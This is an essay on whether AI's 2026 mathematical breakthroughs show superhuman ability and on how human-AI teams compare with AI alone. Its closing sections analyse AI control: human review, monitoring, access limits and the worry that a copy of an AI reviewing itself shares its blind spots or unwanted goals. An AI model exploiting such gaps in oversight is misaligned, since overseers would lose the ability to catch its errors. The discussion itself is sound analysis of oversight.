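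*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains how the proof works. The proof starts by assuming that a faster method exists. That method could be used to shrink a certain kind of network, which tests whether the words in a list are all different and is built from parts that each look at no more than three bits. The smaller network could then be shrunk the same way, and so on. But a separate argument proves that these networks have a minimum size, so the faster method can't exist. The value 9/4 comes from geometry. The proof assigns each calculation a number that behaves like a distance, and the critical case looks like a tripod with three equal arms.

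Nobody had got far along this route before. Strassen's successors spent decades lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication by small amounts, while the best lower bounds improved only the constant in front of n². The October method was also new. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes it as completely different from the approach behind the earlier records.

People understood the October method quickly. Maier reports that within weeks Rafael Pass had found an independent proof, and that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam had extended the result and shown that its approach could never get below 9/4. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) was available as a guide for other researchers by the end of October. The proof of the limit is harder. It is 111 pages long and depends on other new papers,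 and a week after its release Maier had found no public assessment by a specialist.

The result is better evidence for the qualitative view than the curve records are. More people and more years would not have helped anyone reach an exponent of 2, because no such method exists. Most researchers believed otherwise, and they had to give up that belief to find the truth.

### Three famous conjectures

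The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication, such as the rule that turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). A rule's "Jacobian determinant" measures how much it stretches areas near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind reverses the first. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the rule that turns (x, y) into (x − y², y) reverses it. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, and AI found one after people had failed to settle the question for decades. A computer can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output, so people could know that AI's solution was right without understanding it.

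The smooth Poincaré conjecture says that there are no "exotic" spheres in four dimensions. An exotic sphere can be stretched into an ordinary one if the stretching may create sharp creases, but not if it must stay smooth. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that exotic spheres exist in some higher dimensions, but nobody knew whether they existed in four. Topologists proposed candidates for decades, and several turned out to be ordinary spheres. An internal OpenAI model constructed exotic four-dimensional spheres in papers dated 4 December 2026, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. The main result has a Lean proof, but it is too recent for anyone to say how original the construction is.

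Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, along with a more general version. This is the clearest example of a result that involved a new idea. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,627 primes below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference stays roughly within the square root of the range, which for a million is 1,000.

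Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system with q elements. The count is close to q, with an error of about the square root of q. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary proof. He constructed a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and his trick was to make each solution a root repeated m times. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeats, so if there are N solutions, mN can't exceed d, and N is at most d/m.

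A simplified example shows why repetition helps. Let q be 10,000, and suppose that the polynomial's degree is 10,000m + 20,000. The number of solutions is then at most 10,000 + 20,000/m. This bound is a useless 30,000 when m = 1, but it falls to 10,200 when m = 100, which exceeds q by only twice the square root of q.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to prime numbers, because repeated roots involve derivatives and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. By Alpöge's account, he had in mind combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right place to apply them. Claude then took over much of the work. The proof replaces repeated roots with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift replaces one repetition of a root. Claude proposed using about √X lifts for primes up to X, or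 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Stepanov's proof also needs about √q repetitions.

People devised the outline of the proof more than fifty years ago, and theta lifts were already a standard tool, but the way of combining them was new. Most human breakthroughs would fit that description too. The proof was also joint work, so it is weak evidence about what Claude could have done with nobody to guide it.

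### Can people understand the proofs?

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, 2,000 hours a year, would take 24 years. Aaronson expects mathematicians to take years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Alpöge, who says he has not yet mastered all the mathematics involved, expects much shorter arguments to follow soon. In *The Singularity*, the mathematical physicist Woit (2026) complains that most results now arrive as huge amounts of code that people can't read, and that almost everyone has to wait for those with the best AI agents to turn the code into something readable.

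On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, and Aaronson reported that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One result was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. That night she said OpenAI's paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, with irrelevant citations and important claims scattered across the text. She used an OpenAI model to piece together one central part.

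Proofs in this field often depend on a code, a way of writing a message with so much repetition that someone can test it by reading a few symbols. This proof used a "completely new bizarre code", which she called "alien craziness". But she thought a proof with a more natural code might exist, and that people could learn a lot from the strange one.

Bad writing and length can both make a proof hard to read, but neither is a sign of higher intelligence, since a clumsy human can write badly and a fast machine can write at length. Only the unfamiliar code is evidence for the qualitative view. If researchers can explain that code to graduate students in a few years, it will resemble AlphaZero's chess ideas, which people had missed but could learn. This has already happened with the October method for matrix multiplication.

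### Would people have got there eventually?

People could not already prove the Riemann hypothesis, unless someone had done so without announcing it, so the first premise of the substitution view is false if taken literally. Defenders of the view can weaken the premise to say that people would have found the same results with more time.

There is good evidence for this in some cases. Aaronson writes that many colleagues had been close to one of the quantum-computing results in the October release. On another problem, people knew in 1998 only that the answer lay between 2 and 6, and they had narrowed it to between 3 and 4 before AI solved it. *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) reports that a person set a record for gaps between prime numbers in September 2026, and that AI then beat it.

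The most famous AI result of the year, on the Riemann hypothesis, may have been within human reach. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released another proposed proof, by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that it was "all human, with no AI", and that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been examining it for months and thought it looked good so far. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) also reports that Masullo says he used no AI. If Masullo's proof is right, people could prove the hypothesis without AI and didn't need more time to do it.

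Other problems had been harder for people to solve. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. An attempted proof that Aaronson discussed in 2019 turned out to be wrong, and AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, as he reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). That month Anthropic and OpenAI proved a 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs show that a certain calculation with matrices needs more than a polynomial number of steps, although Anthropic's gives a somewhat higher minimum. When two people make the same discovery at once, it is often because the field was ready for it. Here the field had apparently been ready for 47 years, and the proofs came because AI had improved.

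A rough rule gives a sense of the time people might have needed. If a problem has been open for T years, and there is nothing special about the present moment, the chance that it would stay open for more than t further years is

T/(T + t)

The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so this rule gives a 50% chance that people would have needed more than another 167 years to solve it, and a 9% chance that they would have needed more than another 1,670. Suppose, to use a made-up round number, that each of the 372 problems had been open for 30 years. The rule then predicts that about eleven would have lasted another thousand years. That is probably too many, because AI is likely to have solved the easier problems first, and mathematics now has more researchers and better tools. But the rule shows how both views could be right about the same list, since people could have solved most of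 the problems given time, while a few were out of reach in practice.

The claim that people would eventually have matched AI's achievements can't be refuted unless it comes with a time limit. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, criticises sceptics who respond to each AI achievement by saying nobody ever doubted it was possible, then name a new one that would really impress them. People who think AI only does human tasks faster and cheaper could avoid this by saying in advance how long they expect people to need. An AI company could then use AI to solve a set of open mathematical problems and keep the solutions secret while mathematicians worked on the same problems without AI. If the mathematicians solved most of them within a few decades, AI would mainly have been faster. If they made no progress on some of them in a century, it would be hard to argue that they only needed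 more time. It would be difficult, however, to find mathematicians willing to give up AI for that long.

A quicker test is whether people can understand the AI's solution. Finding a proof usually requires understanding it, so if the best mathematicians still couldn't follow its central idea after many years and patient explanations, extra time would hardly have helped them to find it. But understanding a proof doesn't show that people could have found it, because a person can follow in an afternoon an idea that nobody would have had in a thousand years.

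### Answers that a computer can check

In nearly all of these cases, a computer could confirm the answer, for example by putting points into a curve's equation, comparing a seed with the published one, or checking a Lean proof line by line. When checking is this easy, developers can run thousands of attempts and train models on the ones that pass.

AI results without a Lean proof have been less reliable. Maier reports that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry papers in October after a sign error was found, and that none of them had a Lean proof. According to Aaronson, as of 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, but several results without one had not held up.

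AI is also weaker at work that only a person can grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and writing, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of automatic tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better human work, so asking them to check it would not have solved the problem.

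*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) suggests that AI can exceed expert judgement in AI research. It tested Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments in every case, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so the best model that month would have been about a quarter as efficient as those attempts.

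The two results are compatible. Efficiency requires a measure of progress, and in *TasteVal* each experiment gave the model some feedback on whether it was on the right track. Epoch AI's tasks gave no such feedback, and the model had to judge what a reader would find important. AI may therefore be excellent at judging how to reach a defined goal but poor at judging which results matter. The rapid improvement in *TasteVal* is a reason not to assume this weakness is permanent, but Epoch AI's study is newer and tested stronger models.

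The mathematical results are still impressive. A check can confirm that an answer is right, but it gives no hint of where to find one, and blind guessing would never produce a proof of 17 million lines. Human mathematicians could use Lean too, and they had been checking one another's proofs for centuries before it existed. The need for a check limits the fields in which AI has outdone people, but it has little bearing on whether AI outdid them in mathematics.

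People still do an important part of the work, which is posing the problems. Aaronson writes that AI has overtaken those who cared about "crisply-stated problems", but people had stated nearly all of those problems. Bernhard Riemann had to notice a pattern in the primes before anybody could try to prove it. Lean can check whether a proof follows from its definitions, but it can't measure whether a new definition or conjecture is worth studying. Mathematicians usually find that out over decades, by seeing how much other work builds on it, and the AI results of 2026 are too new to judge that way.

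## Should AI be compared with people alone or with people using AI?

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 was joint work with Claude. If the proof counts as the work of a person with a powerful tool, it doesn't show that machines have surpassed people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favour this way of counting and think AI acting alone should be compared with a person who uses AI, a standard that AI might never exceed however much it improved.

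### Tools, not biology

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human ability "is not constrained by biology". Narayanan's keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, illustrates this with a visitor from the ancient past. We would seem superintelligent to that visitor, although our brains are no better, because we have learned so much more and have better tools. The argument runs as follows:

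1. In most tasks, learning and tools limit what people can do, and biology doesn't.
2. AI is a tool.
3. When AI improves, people who use it can therefore do more.
4. So the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI.

Narayanan describes this comparison as a race that he thinks people can win. He calls the result "co-superintelligence" and compares the person to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it lifts the load.

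The visitor has the same kind of brain as we do, so the example can't show how a different kind of mind would perform with the same tools. AI also differs from most earlier tools. A calculator does nothing until somebody decides what to calculate, but an AI agent can often do a whole task by itself. Researchers can therefore measure how well an agent does alone and what a person adds.

### What the person adds

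Suppose a person scores 60 out of 100 on a test and an AI scores 80. The table shows three scores they might get as a team.

| Team's score | Gain over the person alone | Gain over the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 14 | −6 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 88 | 28 | 8 |

The person benefits from the AI in every case but improves on it only in the last. A team can score 80 if the person just copies the AI's answers. If that score counted as human intelligence, no AI could ever exceed human intelligence, because a person could copy even a perfect AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim would then be true by definition. The claim is informative about human ability only if the team has to beat the AI.

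Whether a person using AI outperforms the AI alone depends on whose answer the person trusts when the two disagree. Suppose the AI alone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the person alone answers 60. If their mistakes are independent, both are right on 48 questions, only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. A person who always trusted the right answer when either had it would score 92. A person who rejected half of the AI's 32 correct answers would lose 16 points and gain at most 12 from their own answers, so the team would score at most 76, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

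A better AI leaves less for the person to add. If the AI scores 95, the person gets 3 questions right that the AI gets wrong, and the AI gets 38 right that the person gets wrong. Even if the person caught all 3 of the AI's mistakes, they would have to accept more than 92% of those 38 correct answers for the team to outscore the AI alone.

### The rise and decline of chess teams

Chess has the longest record of teams that combine people and computers. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament that was open to any such combination. Teeming Multitudes (2010) quotes an essay in which Garry Kasparov recalled that a strong player with a fairly weak laptop was too good for Hydra, a chess supercomputer. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. HiLobrow's *Chess Match (11)* quotes Kasparov's explanation that the amateurs were better than their grandmaster opponents at getting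 their computers to examine positions deeply.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances by freestyle teams between 2005 and 2008 with about as many by computers alone. The teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the moves chosen by Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. People probably improved the play, though less decisively than the tournament stories suggest.

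In centaur chess, the person's job was often to choose between programs that disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the programs became so strong that choosing between them no longer helped. It later became useful again because newer programs work on different principles, but now another program makes the choice.

The same happened in correspondence chess, in which players have days to think and may use computers. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. He used to win by researching positions more thoroughly than his opponents. In one game, programs of the time recommended a line that led to a draw, but he found a winning rook move whose benefits lay further ahead than they could calculate. After programs based on neural networks arrived, strong tournaments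 regularly ended without any wins, and one of Edwards's wins in the world final came from a clerical error.

The draws show that a person with a chess program can rarely improve on its moves enough to beat another person with a program. They don't prove that the players add nothing, since perfect chess may also end in a draw.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person can hardly do better in chess than defer to the machine. They attribute this to human slowness, which they consider irrelevant to most other work. Correspondence chess makes that explanation doubtful, because players have plenty of time and a computer to calculate quickly. If people lacked only speed, their judgement should still improve on the computer's play. Programs now also seem to judge positions better than people do.

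### Teams against their better member

Outside chess, the broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone covered 106 experiments, most of them on AI older than modern language models. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the team 69% and the AI alone 73%.

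Generative AI has not changed this pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than about 70% of people working alone. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so the average team would beat only about 36% of the scores of the better one.

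The shortfall was 0.23 in 2024, but the two analyses cover almost entirely different experiments, so the problem may not be getting worse. Without the most unusual experiments, the new figure is 0.20. The standard is also slightly unfair to teams, because the partner that scores higher in an experiment sometimes does so only by luck.

Medical trials show how a team can lose to its own AI. In each of these, doctors diagnosed written cases.

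| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Two ways of working with AI | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The first row shows a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* The second shows a trial by Everett and colleagues. The third comes from Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues' *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026), which also summarises the other two trials. The trials scored doctors differently, so the percentages are comparable only within a row.

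The kidney trial included 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses before they saw GPT-5's. When a doctor was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer in only 85 of 178 cases. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a bad suggestion. The doctors did worse than the AI because they trusted it too little, like the invented person who rejects half of its correct answers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar finding about radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight.

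Doctors might contribute more with real patients than with written cases, because a written case already contains the relevant facts, while in a hospital someone has to notice and collect them. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat human clinicians in only a third of direct comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

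### When people improve on the machine

People using AI can outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, but people who talked to GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama 3.1, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers.

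Being able to talk with the AI seems to matter. In a second set of experiments, 1,621 people answered questions either alone or with a recommendation and explanation from an AI they couldn't talk to. On every question the AI got wrong, those who saw its advice did worse than those who worked alone. Someone who can reply may be able to question a doubtful step or supply a missing one. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people who were better at working out what the AI knew got better results with it, though they were no better at solving problems alone.

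GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were old models by late 2026, and stronger models leave fewer mistakes for people to fix. People may be able to contribute for longer by doing a different part of the work from the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when people and AI divided the task, although the experiments differed in other ways that might explain the result.

A person who forecasts less accurately than an AI can still improve on the AI's forecasts if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the AI's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points and the person's by 15. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two forecasts is typically off by about 9. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is off by about 12, which is worse than the AI alone. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about groups of AI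 forecasters, where adding a weaker model with different errors can help more than adding a stronger one that duplicates the others' information.

In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), an AI system was slightly less accurate than prediction markets on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market prices gave better results than the prices alone. A formula combined the two, so nobody had to decide when to trust the AI. AI forecasters have since matched superforecasters on one test, so people may now have less to add.

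People who use AI directly get much more varied results. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) had people forecast real events with or without a language model. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | Error score |
|---|---|
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 31.7 |
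| People without AI | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 10.4 |
| AI alone, average of four models | 5.5 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 3.8 |

The people who used AI to check a guess would have done better by answering 50% every time. Ming's notes suggest that they used it to confirm what they already thought. The most successful people considered what might make a forecast wrong and let the model handle the data. But each of these groups had only nine people, and Ming sorted them by how they had worked, so better forecasters may simply have chosen the better method.

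If an AI is much better than people at a task, a person may add little. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) compared how well managers, investors and AI models predicted which of 30 projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more money. The best model put about 79% of pairs in the right order, and the best human about 60%. No combination of people and AI beat that model. However, the humans were not trained forecasters, and superforecasters might have added more.

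### Authority without better judgement

Narayanan's other reply doesn't depend on the team's score. He argues that even when AI does most of the thinking, people can choose the goals, judge what matters and answer for the outcome. He compares this to the change from rowing boats to engine-powered ships. Engines replaced the rowers, but someone still had to decide where the ship should go.

Keeping the final say over machines would not make people the better thinkers. A patient decides whether to have an operation because it is the patient's body, even though the surgeon understands the operation far better. People could likewise keep authority over machines that were better at every kind of reasoning, and that might be an excellent arrangement.

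Judging what matters is partly a skill, though, and people still seem better at it in some fields. In Epoch AI's test on its own research, models had trouble identifying the most important findings. A researcher who can identify them adds something to the team now. If AI caught up, the researcher would lose that advantage but could still be accountable for the published result.

Narayanan's race between people with AI and AI alone depends on both skill and authority. He wants people to win partly by not letting AI act alone in ways that threaten human control. He considers a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people dystopian, even if the systems behave well. A law against such companies would keep people in charge, but it wouldn't show that people run companies better than AI. Co-superintelligence is partly a prediction about what people can achieve with AI and partly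 a policy for who should be in control. Narayanan says co-superintelligence isn't guaranteed and that people might one day be unable to keep up with AI.

### Can people oversee work they cannot judge?

The choice of comparison also affects how hard AI seems to control. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that AI is much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people using AI. They prefer audits, monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, limits on what the system can access, and automatic cut-offs. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect the reviewer to start approving decisions without scrutiny or the company to lose business to a less careful rival.

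Critics doubt that this would be enough. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes the claim that control can work without alignment, which means giving AI goals that match what people want. Control without alignment is hardest when people can no longer judge the AI's work.

If an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, a reviewer who catches half of the bad decisions but also blocks 4% of the good ones will stop 25 bad decisions and 38 good ones. The review makes the results less accurate, but it is still worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's pay, if a bad decision does more than about one and a half times as much harm as blocking a good one. In medicine or banking, a bad decision could easily do far more harm than that. A reviewer can therefore be useful without being a better thinker than the AI.

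Now suppose the reviewer has the same authority but can't tell good decisions from bad ones, and blocks 4% of both. The review stops only 2 bad decisions and still blocks 38 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad decision does more than 19 times as much harm as blocking a good one.

A person reviewing an AI's work could ask another AI for help. Narayanan and Kapoor propose that simpler, more reliable systems oversee more capable ones. This works if the simpler system can recognise the other's mistakes. In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can check a proof that nobody understands, but few other fields have anything like it. If the helper is a copy of the AI under review, it may share its blind spots or unwanted goals. A person using AI may then score as well as the AI alone and still be unable to catch its mistakes.

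Access limits and cut-offs don't require anyone to understand the AI's reasoning. A bank can stop an AI from moving more than a certain amount of money without knowing the reason for the transfer. But if an AI recommends a cancer treatment, a doctor who can't judge the advice has to either trust it or do without the AI's help.
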